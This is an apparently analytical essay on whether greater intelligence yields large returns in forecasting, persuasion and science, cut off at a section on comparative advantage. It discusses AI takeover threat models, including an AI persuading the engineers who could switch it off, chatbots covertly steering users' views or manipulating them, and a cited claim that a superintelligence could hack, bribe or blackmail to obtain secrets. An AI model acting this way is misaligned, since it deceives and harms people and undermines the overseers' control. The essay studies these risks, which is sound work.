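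Chaos can even help someone steer, because small pushes have large effects. In the 1980s NASA sent ISEE-3, a spacecraft launched for a different purpose, to meet a comet. The trip took little fuel because small, well-timed burns set up a series of close passes by the Moon.

Feedback also weakens one of Ball's arguments against AI takeover. He thinks a takeover would involve too many steps that depend on unpredictable systems, hidden knowledge and other people's procedures. If a plan has ten steps and each has an 80 per cent chance of working, the whole plan has only an 11 per cent chance. But if the planner can notice a failed step and try once more with the same odds, each step's chance rises to 96 per cent and the plan's to 66 per cent, even though the planner is no better at predicting anything. But a failed attempt to seize power may alert everyone else, which might prevent a second try.

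Steering a chaotic system requires seeing what is happening, acting on it in time and continuing to do so, because the system soon drifts off course when the steering stops. Other people may also be steering it. A commenter on *Superintelligence is not omniscience* argues that someone who can react faster than an intruder can undo the intruder's interference with much less intelligence, and can choose moves at random to make them hard to predict. So a superintelligence that couldn't predict a country's politics might still manage them from day to day, but only if it already had good information and some way of acting on it.

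### Cloud laws

More may also be predictable than people realise. Noah Smith suggests that some regularities are too complicated and diffuse for a person to grasp or explain, without being chaotic. He calls them "cloud laws", and his main example is language. Researchers spent decades looking for simple rules that would let a machine hold a conversation, with little success. Language models now do it easily, though nobody can write down the rules they follow. Smith wonders whether turbulence, plasmas and perhaps whole economies might also follow cloud laws.

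Weather forecasting gives the idea some support. In 2023 Google DeepMind built a model called GraphCast by training it on about forty years of weather records, without programming in the equations of the atmosphere. It beat the leading European simulation on about 90 per cent of the measures DeepMind tested, and it produced a ten-day forecast in under a minute, while the simulation needed a supercomputer. It had evidently learned shortcuts for predicting a process that looks irreducible in its details. Its forecasts still got worse with each day ahead, as chaos theory implies they must.

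Smith's suggestion is harder to support for politics, because cloud laws take a lot of data to learn. Language models trained on trillions of words, all written by people to be understood, but the United States has held only sixty presidential elections. Records of what people buy, read and say to each other are far more plentiful, and a machine with access to them might find patterns that no pollster could. The tournaments haven't tested this, because most of their bots are language models that search the news and reason about it in words, much as the Pros do.

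## Persuasion

A machine that predicts events well still needs some way to act on what it knows, and persuading people is one of the easiest. A system with no hands, money or legal rights could use those of people willing to help it. If persuasive ability kept rising far beyond the human level, a superintelligence would need few resources of its own to become powerful. If it levelled off near that of a good salesman, the superintelligence would have to get resources some other way, and people would have more chances to notice.

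### Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction

Alongside their prediction about forecasting, Narayanan and Kapoor predicted in their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained humans at persuading people "to act against their own self-interest". As with forecasting, they were most confident in the prediction when the humans worked in teams with simple automated tools. The prediction doesn't cover changing someone's mind about a tax or getting them to switch to an equally good brand of soap.

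They think machines far outperform people only at tasks where some human limitation severely hampers us, as slowness does in chess, and that few real tasks are like this. In persuasion, as in forecasting, they think chance leaves skilled people little room to improve. They also criticise the usual persuasion experiments. Many only ask people whether they believe a claim, so participants risk nothing by being persuaded. In others, participants risk a small loss, such as a £20 bonus that would go to charity instead, but people often give to charity anyway.

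### Debaters and canvassers against AI

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tried hard to give the human persuaders a fair chance in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. Their four experiments covered 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted by text with either a person or an AI model, not knowing which, and then rated the proposal again. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. The table shows how far each kind of persuader moved people, compared with a control group that chatted about a non-political topic.

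| Persuader | Average shift, in points out of 100 |
|---|---|
| 132 ordinary online workers | 4.7 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 |
| 43 of the same debaters, after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI models | About 13 |

The tournament started with 1,154 people. All the debaters had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the topics, spent about eight paid hours researching them and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The canvassers had typically held about 10,000 such conversations in their careers.

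The coaching let debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have said at any point in their earlier conversations. They then made 54 per cent more factual claims per conversation but became only one point more persuasive, which could be due to chance. Even the best debater had an estimated effect of 9.9 points. Among people who had opposed a proposal, 48 per cent supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent across the groups of human persuaders.

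The fourth experiment used real money. Participants talked to an AI or to one of 18 canvassers, whose firm had raised money for Save the Children for seven years, and could then give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with the control group, the canvassers raised an extra 6.6 pence per person and the AI an extra 21.3 pence, just over three times as much.

All of this happened in typed conversations between strangers, a format that suits language models better than canvassers. Hackenburg and colleagues accept that people might be more persuasive face to face, or with an audience that already trusts them.

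### Volume, speed and tailoring

The AI's replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters' averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds. When Hackenburg and colleagues made the AI write replies of about the debaters' length and wait about as long before sending them, its lead over the coached debaters fell from 4.1 points to zero, give or take 1.7. It also made fewer checkable claims, about 12 per conversation instead of about 37. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims accounted for 89 per cent of the variation in persuasiveness. The researchers restricted length and speed together, so the experiment can't separate their effects.

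Tailoring arguments to the listener seems to matter much less. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, an earlier study of nearly 77,000 people by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, found that personal information about the listener added only 0.43 points to an effect of 8.5. Argyle et al. (2025) also found that tailored messages had little benefit over a single generic one.

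These results weaken a popular argument for superhuman persuasion. The argument is that great salesmen, politicians and cult leaders each win over different people, so a machine that combined their methods could win over almost anyone. But if people differed that much in what persuades them, information about the listener should increase persuasion by more than half a point. The models in the earlier project were given little beyond the person's opinion, their reasons for it and nine facts such as age and party, however, and a system that had read years of someone's messages might do better.

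Both sides of the wider dispute can cite the results from the slowed-down AI. At human speed it was no better than a well-prepared debater, so there is no sign that it had found arguments beyond human reach. But Narayanan and Kapoor consider speed irrelevant to most tasks, and in this task speed seems to explain most of the AI's advantage. If a machine could beat the debaters by saying more in the same conversation, they can't have been close to the limit of persuasion.

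The earlier project also gives a rough estimate of returns to scale. Models trained with ten times as much computing power were about 1.6 points more persuasive, and the leading models of the time moved people by 10.6 points. At that rate, doubling the effect would take nearly five million times as much computing power. This is a long extrapolation, and computing power isn't the same as intelligence. Changes in training can also matter more than size, since two versions of GPT-4o of about the same size differed by 3.5 points. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that an AI combining the best model, instructions and training methods could move people by 15.9 points, or by 26.1 points among those who initially disagreed.

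More persuasive models also tended to be less accurate. When the researchers told a version of GPT-4o to pack its arguments with information, the share of its claims that were accurate fell from 78 to 62 per cent. The errors were probably a by-product of making so many claims, because telling another model to invent facts did not make it more persuasive. Listeners can't be relied on to notice false claims. In the contest with the debaters, people who heard a larger share of them were hardly more likely to think the other side had made things up.

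### Eight weeks of hints

The people in those experiments had agreed to talk with a stranger for a few minutes. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested how well a chatbot could persuade people who were using it for their own purposes. They built a chatbot that resembled ChatGPT, had American voters use it for four weeks, and then randomly divided 3,160 of them into three groups. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot quietly argued against the user's view of universal basic income (a regular payment to everyone) whenever the conversation offered a natural opening. The other two groups used an ordinary chatbot, and at the end one of them also had a single conversation with a bot that openly argued against their view.

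The eight weeks of hints moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, and the one open conversation moved it by 0.36. On a yes-or-no question about paying everyone $1,500 a month, the hints shifted answers by about 1 percentage point, which is too small to distinguish from zero, and the conversation shifted them by about 21 points.

The chatbot with the hidden purpose raised basic income in only 3.4 per cent of conversations, and 40 per cent of the group never saw it mentioned, even though the researchers had added economic news and suggested questions to bring the subject up more often. The argument was also weak when it did come up, with about 54 words per conversation on basic income, against 212 in the open debate. The AI's advantage over the debaters seems to have come from making a large number of claims, which it can't do when it has to hide its purpose.

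Timing partly explains the tenfold difference. Velez and colleagues measured the effect of the open conversation immediately, whereas some of the hints were weeks old by the final survey. Among people who'd had an opening for the argument within the previous day, they estimate that the argument moved those who received it by 0.14 standard deviations, about two-fifths of the effect of the open conversation. That estimate is less reliable than the main result because the researchers did not randomize who had a recent opening.

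Users who received the hints rated the chatbot as slightly more biased and were slightly less willing to keep using it, so a company that tried this might lose customers. But noticing persuasion doesn't stop it from working. People in the open debate could clearly see that the bot was trying to persuade them, and it still moved them by 21 points.

The chatbot had instructions to be subtle and to mention basic income at most once in any relevant conversation. A more intelligent one might find better openings, but like any persuader, it would still be limited by its audience's attention and by what people wanted to talk about. Velez and colleagues cite figures from Anthropic showing that elections and voting came up in about 0.5 per cent of Americans' conversations with Claude in late September 2026, weeks before the midterms.

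### Stakes, staying power and opposition

Most of the persuasive effect wears off. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months after the policy conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, indistinguishable from zero. After four and a half months, they could no longer detect any effect on donations. Repeated conversations might make a change of opinion last, but nobody has tested that for open persuasion.

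Opinions that matter more to people also seem harder to shift. PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions* describes trials in which a six-minute conversation with a chatbot moved American voters' support for a presidential candidate by nearly four points out of 100. That is more than campaign advertisements usually achieve, but much less than the 13-point shift on policy proposals.

Changing people's opinions is also different from getting them to act. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had AI models ask people to sign real petitions under their own names. In the second of two experiments, this raised the share who signed by 19.7 percentage points. But the AI mainly got signatures from people who already sympathised with the cause, and packing the conversation with facts, the approach that worked best for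 changing opinions, was the least effective at getting people to sign.

None of these actions was seriously against anyone's interest, so they don't test Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction. Two other experiments come closer. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026) describes one where AI systems with hidden manipulative aims moved people towards harmful financial and emotional choices. In the other, a quiz with cash prizes, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was better than paid human persuaders at talking people into wrong answers, which cost them money. But people who take bad advice in a quiz think they are helping themselves, and the human persuaders were not trained professionals. Critics who call the prediction false therefore go too far, but one of its main supports, the idea that skilled people are already near the limit of persuasiveness, now looks wrong for ordinary persuasion.

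Narayanan and Kapoor might also dispute the comparison, because in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* they count people's tools, including AI, as part of human ability. A canvasser who pasted in an AI's replies would presumably do as well as the AI, but Hackenburg and colleagues had disabled copying and pasting. If such a canvasser counts as a human persuader, the prediction is almost impossible to refute. It is also less reassuring, because the canvasser would be relying on a machine to decide what to say.

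The experiments had no organised opposition either. In real politics, someone who hears an AI argue for a policy may soon hear another AI argue against it, and the two might largely cancel out. People can also learn to resist: *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026) reports that a short exercise in how language models work cut participants' odds of giving in to a persuasive AI by 42 per cent. Some people will refuse to talk to an AI at all. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, point out that most studies force people to hear the AI and don't consider whether those people see this kind of campaigning as legitimate.

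### Salesmanship or control

The gains measured so far would make an AI a better salesperson. An AI that raises three times as much as a professional fundraiser would be very valuable to a charity, and one that could get enough voters to listen might decide a close election. To take control, an AI would have to persuade particular people, such as soldiers or the engineers who can switch it off, to make sacrifices and keep making them while others tried to talk them out of it. Small and mostly temporary changes in average opinion are weak evidence that any AI could do this.

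*My brush with superhuman persuasion* argues that contrived contests, such as an AI debating a human in front of a judge, probably reveal nothing about superhuman persuasion. If that is right, the contests' modest results give sceptics little evidence that superhuman persuasion is impossible.

*Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* argues that people will usually have good reason to trust a powerful AI, and so objects to comparing it to a salesman. In the paper's view, the danger depends on whether people notice the occasional piece of bad advice and bother to check it. A finance minister whose AI adviser had been right about every budget for ten years might accept its next recommendation without any persuasion. The AI would have earned that trust by being good at economics, so even a low ceiling on persuasive skill would not limit its influence.

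There is little evidence about trust of this kind. In the eight-week experiment, the hints moved people who already trusted the chatbot by 0.060 standard deviations and other people by 0.021, but the difference could easily be due to chance. Participants had used the chatbot for only a month when the hints began, mostly for things like planning trips and checking facts.

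## How far reasoning can replace experiment and know-how

Discovery depends on the outside world more than prediction or persuasion does. Forecasters need news and persuaders need listeners, both of which are easy to find. But to learn whether a new drug damages the liver, researchers have to give it to living things and wait. According to the limited-returns argument about science, new facts come from contact with the world, so a better mind with no more contact than we have would soon run out of things to learn.

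### Thinkism

In *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, Kevin Kelly (2017) uses the term "thinkism" for the belief that only a shortage of thinking power is holding up progress. Kelly argues that nobody could discover how cells age just by reading and thinking about every existing paper, because the papers don't contain the answer. The experiments needed to find it take months or years because they can go no faster than the cell's metabolism. He adds that even physicists a thousand times cleverer than today's would learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider.

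Kelly expects computer simulations to help only up to a point. A simulation runs faster than the real thing because it leaves something out, and someone then has to check it against the real thing to see whether the omission mattered. He thinks a simulation of every molecule in a human body would run more slowly than the body.

Ball extends the argument to business, where a start-up is in effect an experiment. He expects AI to produce many more good predictions but thinks they will be of little use until someone tests them, so he has pushed for automated laboratories that could run thousands of experiments in parallel. In a 2026 essay, the investor Clifford Sosin describes human knowledge as a sparse set of facts and reasoning as a way of filling the space between them. He says this space is smooth in coding and mathematics, so a better reasoner fills it very well. He thinks most of what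 matters is less smooth, and that only new measurements will help there.

The career of the French astronomer Urbain Le Verrier supports both sides. In 1846 he worked out from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus that an unknown planet must be pulling on it. Astronomers in Berlin found Neptune within a degree of his predicted position on the first night they looked. In 1859 he explained a small irregularity in Mercury's orbit the same way, by proposing a planet closer to the Sun. Astronomers searched for decades, but there is no such planet. His reasoning was much the same both times, so astronomers had to use telescopes to find out which prediction was right.

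But in 1915 Einstein correctly explained Mercury's orbit with his general theory of relativity, and he needed no new measurements of the planet to do it. The discrepancy in the orbit had been in print for more than fifty years. So Kelly's remark about the collider goes too far. Cleverer physicists might learn something new from existing data, though they would probably need new data to convince everyone else.

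### Getting more out of each experiment

A better reasoner can also learn more from the same amount of experimenting, and in simple cases one can work out exactly how much more. Suppose exactly one of 1,024 compounds kills a certain bacterium, and each test takes a week. Testing the compounds one at a time would take about ten years on average.

A cleverer experimenter numbers the compounds from 0 to 1,023 in ten-digit binary and prepares ten mixtures. The first mixture contains every compound whose number has 1 as its first digit, the second contains every compound with 1 as its second digit, and so on. The experimenter tests all ten mixtures in the same week. If only the first, second and tenth mixtures kill the bacterium, the compound responsible is number 1100000001, or 769 in decimal.

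Cleverness has cut the search from ten years to a week. But nobody could guarantee finding the compound with only nine yes-or-no tests, because they have just 512 possible combinations of results and there are more compounds than that. Guaranteeing success with fewer tests requires knowing something beforehand. A chemist who could use published work to rule out all but 32 of the compounds would need only five tests, but would be relying on other people's experiments.

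Real screening is more complicated because compounds in a mixture interfere with one another. Laboratories also already test thousands of compounds at a time, and nobody knows how much wasted testing is left for a superintelligence to eliminate.

Some of the knowledge that seems to require new experiments may already be in published research. *It's Time to Take Existential Risk from AI Seriously*, a reply to Ball, argues that many breakthroughs came from connecting fields that nobody had connected before, and that the literature must contain many more such connections. No person can read it all, but a machine could search it systematically. In one clear example from 1986, the information scientist Don Swanson noticed that one set of papers described what fish oil does to the blood, while another described what goes wrong with the blood in Raynaud's syndrome, a circulation disorder. The two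 sets rarely cited each other. Swanson suggested fish oil as a treatment, and a small clinical trial later gave the idea some support.

Most of the reply's own examples are less clear-cut. The theory that an asteroid killed the dinosaurs came from a physicist applying nuclear analysis to a layer of clay. But that analysis was a new measurement, and without it the theory would have been only a guess. The family of weight-loss drugs that includes Ozempic goes back to research on a lizard's venom, but nobody predicted the weight loss, which was discovered during work on diabetes.

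### Whether data set the limit

The essay *Limits to Learning* extends Kelly's point to all minds. It starts from the scaling laws for language models, which are formulas that relate a model's performance to its size and its training data. It treats size as the amount of thinking and data as the amount of observation. The essay argues that AlphaGo Zero became superhuman at Go within days because playing against itself gave it virtually unlimited data, and that there is no similar source of data about the real world.

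The best-known scaling law, which Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind published in 2022, gives some idea of the sizes involved:

error = 1.69 + 406 ÷ *N*^0.34 + 411 ÷ *D*^0.28

*N* is the number of parameters, the model's adjustable numbers, and *D* is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in its training text. The error measures how badly the model predicts the next token. For the team's own model, Chinchilla, which has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, the three terms are 1.69, 0.08 and 0.16. The first term cannot be reduced. An infinitely large model trained on the same text would eliminate only the second, which is about a third of the reducible error. A 2024 re-analysis of the same experiments estimates different constants, which put that share closer to half.

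For this kind of learner, more thinking can't make up for too little data. But *Limits to Learning* applies the formula to intelligence in general, when it describes only one method of training. Ball agrees with the paper about experiments, but points out that models read trillions of lines of code to become good programmers, while people need far fewer. The data term would be much smaller for a learner as efficient as a person, and Ball knows of no law of physics that prevents a learner from being more efficient than that.

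*Limits to Learning* also asks whether you would rather have an IQ of 200 or early access to every research paper of the next fifty years. Most people would probably take the papers. But the papers contain fifty years of other people's thinking as well as their measurements. A fairer and harder choice would be between the higher IQ and fifty years of raw instrument readings.

### Three frames of a falling apple

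The most extreme claim on the other side comes from Yudkowsky. In his 2008 story *That Alien Message*, he wrote that a superintelligence with a webcam would be considering general relativity as a hypothesis by the third frame of a falling apple, though perhaps behind Newton's theory. Ball attributes a stronger claim to him, that a sufficiently intelligent machine could infer relativity from a few still frames of the apple's fall.

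If three frames taken at equal intervals *t* show a falling apple at heights *h*₁, *h*₂ and *h*₃, its acceleration is (*h*₁ − 2*h*₂ + *h*₃) ÷ *t*². Any three heights fit some constant acceleration, so the frames can't show whether the acceleration is constant. Telling Einstein's theory of gravity from Newton's is far harder, because near the Earth's surface the two differ by roughly one part in a billion, or about a nanometre over a fall of one metre. If each pixel covers a millimetre, the camera is about a million times too coarse to detect the difference.

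Yudkowsky could answer that the rest of the picture also contains information, such as the bend of the grass and the colours of the light, and that he only said "hypothesis". A mind that ran through every simple mathematical theory would eventually reach general relativity, whatever it was looking at. But it would also reach a huge number of false theories, and the frames would give it no way to tell which was right, so its list would be little use to anyone who wanted to build something.

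As a counterexample, Ball imagines a baby with an IQ of 1,000 raised by Aristotle in ancient Greece. He doubts that the child would invent all of modern science, because there is a limit to what first principles can explain. The reply to Ball accepts this but argues that the child is a poor model of a superintelligence, which would start with most of what humanity has written down. The reply instead describes an alien mind in a data centre while the rest of the world stands still. Ten thousand copies, each thinking ten times as fast as a person, would do about 274 years of thinking in a day.

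Imagining a frozen world isolates the question well, since nobody can run an experiment in one. After its 274 years, the alien would presumably have transformed mathematics and found many connections like Swanson's. In biology, it might have an excellent list of experiments to try when the world started moving again.

### Know-how that nobody has written down

Experiments are one source of facts that a machine can't find by reading. Another is tacit knowledge, the know-how that people or organisations use but haven't written down, and often can't. As the philosopher Michael Polanyi put it, "we can know more than we can tell". Most cyclists, for instance, don't know that they begin a right turn by steering slightly to the left.

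Noah Smith gives the example of Zeiss, a German company that makes mirrors for the machines that print the most advanced computer chips. If one of the mirrors were the size of Germany, its highest bump would be a millimetre at most. Smith says that nobody, even at Zeiss, knows how the company makes them this smooth, because the method consists of a vast number of small tricks and different employees know different ones. He argues that if anybody could write the method down, Chinese hackers would have stolen it by now, and that if a few former employees could explain it, somebody would have paid them millions for it.

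Ball makes the same point about TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures most of the world's leading chips. Some of its knowledge is secret by law, and some exists only in the company as a whole. He traces the idea to the economist Friedrich Hayek, whose point was slightly different. In a 1945 essay, Hayek argued that no central planner could run an economy, because the facts a planner would need are scattered among millions of people. The manager of a warehouse knows which machine is standing idle today, and a shipping agent knows which boat is half empty. Unlike the cyclist, they could easily put what they know into words, but nobody has collected all these facts, and most are out of date within a week.

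Each kind of knowledge needs a different remedy. Sensors and constant reporting might gather much of the local knowledge Hayek described, perhaps with a copy of an AI system in every warehouse. For tacit knowledge, Smith suggests that companies could equip workers with smart glasses and gloves that record everything they do. An AI could combine the records, identify what the best workers do differently and propose small changes. He thinks American rare-earth refiners might catch up this way with Chinese ones, who spent forty years accumulating tricks.

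Language models are an encouraging precedent, but they learned from far more examples than Zeiss could supply, because it makes relatively few mirrors. A recording also shows what a worker did but not why. Smith expects many of the AI's proposed changes to fail when the factory tries them, so his reply to the argument about tacit knowledge requires more experiments, done faster.

The reply to Ball suggests faster methods. A superintelligence could hack, bribe, blackmail or set up fake suppliers, as people already do. The reply cites nine TSMC engineers, caught by investigators in 2025, who had taken more than a thousand photographs of confidential diagrams for the company's 2-nanometre chips. It also cites the at least eight spies who penetrated the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bomb. These cases show that secrets leak, but not that tacit knowledge leaks with them, because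 a photograph captures only what somebody has already drawn. The Soviet Union tested a close copy of the American plutonium bomb in 1949, but only after building its own reactors and making its own plutonium. Historians often estimate that the spies saved it a year or two.

People who have tacit knowledge are usually the best means of transferring it. TSMC trained American engineers in Taiwan and sent experienced staff to its new plant in Arizona. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that the plant's share of usable chips was slightly higher than at comparable plants in Taiwan. A good way for an AI to get the same knowledge would therefore be to hire the engineers, which would require money and their cooperation.

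### Amodei's limiting factors

Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, tried to turn all this into a framework in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He proposed studying the marginal returns to intelligence, as economists do for labour or land, and listing whatever else limits the result. His list has five items:

- the speed of the outside world, such as how fast cells divide and machines move
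- the need for data, as in particle physics, where theorists have more theories than accelerators can test
- intrinsic complexity, which makes some systems unpredictable even for a very capable mind
- constraints from people, including laws, clinical trials and habits
- physical laws, which nobody can break

Amodei thinks several of these limits will weaken over time, though physical laws will not. A lack of other inputs may severely restrict what AI can do at first, but it may then find ways to work without them, for example by designing an experiment in a dish that replaces one in a living animal. He guessed that powerful AI could compress fifty to a hundred years of progress in biology into five to ten, and he rejected both the idea that everything would change in days and the idea that little would change.

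His case for optimism is that a few discoveries account for much of the progress in biology, and that many could have come earlier. Biologists had known about CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, since the 1980s, but they took about 25 years to turn it into a tool for editing genes. Some experiments had to come first, but part of the delay was apparently because nobody had thought of the idea.

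### Amdahl's law

Amodei guesses that the speedup would be about ten times. The implications follow from the formula used earlier for the thousand fast copies, which computer engineers call Amdahl's law. Gene Amdahl, a designer of large computers, pointed out in 1967 that speeding up one part of a job helps less and less as the other parts take up more of the total time.

Suppose a project takes 100 weeks, 90 spent thinking and 10 spent on experiments. If thinking becomes 100 times faster, the 90 weeks shrink to 0.9 and the project takes 10.9 weeks, about 9.2 times as fast. If thinking becomes 1,000 times faster, the project goes 9.9 times as fast. It can never go more than 10 times as fast, because the experiments would still take 10 weeks even if the thinking took no time.

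Once thinking takes little time, nearly all further gains in speed must come from spending less time on experiments. Suppose the 10 weeks consisted of five two-week experiments, four of which failed. A reasoner good enough to need only two experiments would finish in 4.9 weeks, about 20 times as fast as the original team.

Better reasoning can't always speed up the slowest part of a project. In January 2020 Moderna settled the design of its Covid vaccine two days after Chinese scientists published the virus's genetic sequence. American regulators authorised the vaccine about eleven months later, in December. Nearly all the time in between went on testing and manufacture, so designing the vaccine instantly would have saved only two days. Governments could have saved months by deliberately infecting vaccinated volunteers, as some scientists proposed, but whether to do so was a political choice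 that didn't depend on greater intelligence. However, the design took only two days because researchers had spent decades working out how to make such vaccines, and a superintelligence might have done some of that work faster.

### Mathematics and theoretical computer science in 2026

Reasoning alone has recently achieved the most in mathematics. AI systems needed no laboratory for the Riemann hypothesis or for the Navier–Stokes problem, which Mukunda says had defeated the greatest mathematicians since the 1930s. In theoretical computer science, *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP...* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) refuted two standard assumptions with a proof that came from an internal Anthropic model. One assumption was that, apart from minor savings, no method could find three numbers that add up to zero in a list of *n* numbers in fewer than about *n*² steps. The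 new method takes about *n*^1.9992 steps.

Mathematicians seem to have had what they needed to solve at least one problem decades before an AI solved it. Paul Erdős and two colleagues posed the problem in 1966, and GPT-5.4 Pro solved it using an approach that everyone working on the subject since 1935 had passed over in favour of a more natural one.

These machines got their feedback from a computer program called Lean, which checks a proof line by line and accepts it only if every step follows. The first Lean version of the Riemann proof ran to 17.4 million lines, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #196*, mentions that Anthropic has since used Claude to cut it to 76,000. Lean could check even the first version, which no person could have checked by reading, and could check it again after every change.

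Such results vary widely in practical value. For a list of a billion numbers, *n*^1.9992 is less than 2 per cent smaller than *n*², even before counting the extra work such methods usually involve. The theorem overturned an assumption that specialists had relied on for years, but it won't noticeably speed up any computer. Mukunda doubts that we can extrapolate the trend in mathematics, because the more you know, the harder it is to learn more.

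### Proteins

In November 2026 OpenAI announced in *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* that its general-purpose models could design new proteins by reasoning and writing code, although specialised biology models helped supply the sequences and choose the candidates. The proteins were meant to bind to a chosen target, as many drugs do, and about 11 per cent did, according to UA.News's summary of a report in *Nature*.

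About eight in nine designs failed, and only laboratory tests could show which ones. If the models could have identified the good designs, presumably only those would have been submitted.

But 11 per cent is a high rate for this kind of search, because a protein with a random sequence would almost never bind. If each design has an independent 11 per cent chance, a laboratory that makes 30 of them has a 97 per cent chance of getting at least one that binds. Reasoning has cut a hopeless search down to a few dozen tests, much as the experimenter with the ten mixtures did. It still takes years to find out whether a protein that binds would make a medicine, which has to be safe, reach the right part of the body and do some good there.

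### AI research

AI research is the most important case for believers in high returns to intelligence, because machines that improved themselves might then overcome the other limits. The results so far are more mixed than in mathematics, even though AI research might be expected to resemble it because the work is done entirely on computers.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measures how much of its researchers' work its coding agents can do. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), the agents completed an estimated 46 per cent of tasks that would take a person two to four hours without help in October, up from 23 per cent in March. Their success rate on four-to-eight-hour tasks rose from 13 to 35 per cent. They completed 79 per cent of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but only 25 per cent of those that involved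 writing the code that runs finished models for users. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) adds that some researchers spend $23,000 a day on agents, and that OpenAI still calls humans central to the work.

Doubling the success rate in seven months is very fast improvement, but it doesn't double the speed of research. Suppose a researcher's job consisted entirely of such tasks, all equally long, and each success took none of the researcher's time. The researcher would get through 1.3 times as much work as before at a 23 per cent success rate, and about 1.85 times as much at 46 per cent. In reality, people have to describe the tasks, check the results and clear up after failures, and they do many things they would never hand over. But the calculation also leaves out work that agents can do but nobody would otherwise have had time for.

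Google DeepMind reported in October that its progress had not sped up significantly, even though AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026). Its index of model ability had been rising at a steady rate, and about 88 per cent of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. One model scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and organisational investment.

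In an interview published on 29 November, DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in the lab's recent gains, The News International reported. The October finding deserves more weight because it rests on measurements, while Kavukcuoglu has a commercial interest in promoting the lab's models. But the situation may have changed within a few weeks, or AI's help may be important without yet speeding up progress. A lab whose problems get harder every year might need that help just to maintain its old pace.

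Narayanan distinguishes handing over tasks from automating a process, and both from faster progress. He points out that AI now writes nearly all the code at many software companies. These companies release software somewhat faster than before, but it isn't clear that users are better off. He expects people to keep doing the work between the tasks, which is essential but hard to specify, so the human bottleneck would remain even if machines could do every task that anyone can write down.

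Part of research is deciding what to try. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) had models choose the better proposal from each of 92 pairs of ideas for AI safety research. The best model agreed with the experts' verdicts 60 per cent of the time, against an estimated 77 per cent for people. With only 92 pairs, random guessing would often score within five points of 50 per cent, so even 60 per cent is weak evidence of any judgement. When Sarah Wang reran the test in November, two newer models scored near chance and one scored below it, although models had improved greatly at nearly everything else in the meantime. The experts may be wrong about some of the pairs, and nobody will know until someone carries out the projects.

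### Where reasoning was enough

METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, studied which kinds of discovery had sped up. Its note, *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026), covers public records up to August, before the most famous proofs. The sharpest change was in finding security flaws in software. OpenSSL, a library that encrypts much of the internet's traffic, reported 6 flaws in all of 2025 and 39 by 5 August 2026. Mathematics had probably sped up too, though METR found that harder to measure.

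Finding software flaws resembles proving theorems in two ways. All the facts are available at the start, because a program's code determines what it will do, just as axioms determine what follows from them. Checking is also quick and reliable and takes few resources, since an attack on a test computer either works or doesn't, so a machine can try and discard a million bad guesses overnight. METR quotes Anthropic's account of engineers with no formal security training who asked a model to find a flaw in the evening and had a working attack the next morning.

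This is only partly true of proteins. The relevant physics is well known, but nobody can calculate it exactly for a large molecule, and testing each prediction requires a laboratory. Checking a research judgement may take years, and people may still disagree about the result.

But METR's third group of records shows that the two conditions aren't sufficient. These records track improvements to algorithms, where all the work happens on a computer and timing can show who is ahead. METR found no clear acceleration in any of the seven it examined. The chess program Stockfish has gained about 50 rating points a year since 2013, and only one accepted change credits a language model, for making the program 0.6 per cent faster. In a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible, AI had made five contributions that together made up a fairly small part of the progress.

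METR calls this something of a puzzle and suggests that people may have spent far more on hunting for flaws, that AI may be worse at this kind of problem, or that companies may be keeping their improvements secret. There may also be less left to find in Stockfish, because volunteers have been automatically testing small changes to it for more than a decade, whereas hardly anyone had ever had time to check all of OpenSSL for mistakes.

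Fields can also move from one group to the other. For most of the twentieth century, finding a protein's shape meant growing crystals of it and firing X-rays at them, which could take years. Biologists put the results in a public database, and when it held about 170,000 shapes, DeepMind trained AlphaFold on them. AlphaFold has since predicted about 200 million more, mostly well enough to be useful, with no new crystals. Those predictions relied on fifty years of other people's experiments. Nobody has a comparable collection for ageing, Kelly's example, and making one would mean following many people or animals as they grew old.

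## Comparative advantage and human wages

Many economists doubt that people would lose all paid work even if machines could outdo them at research, forecasting and persuasion. They usually rely on David Ricardo's 1817 theory of comparative advantage, which implies that two parties can both gain from trade even if one is better at everything. In Ricardo's example, England needs 100 hours of work to make some cloth and 120 to make some wine, while Portugal needs 90 and 80. If England makes the cloth for both countries and Portugal makes the wine, England saves 20 hours and Portugal saves 10.

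### A worked example

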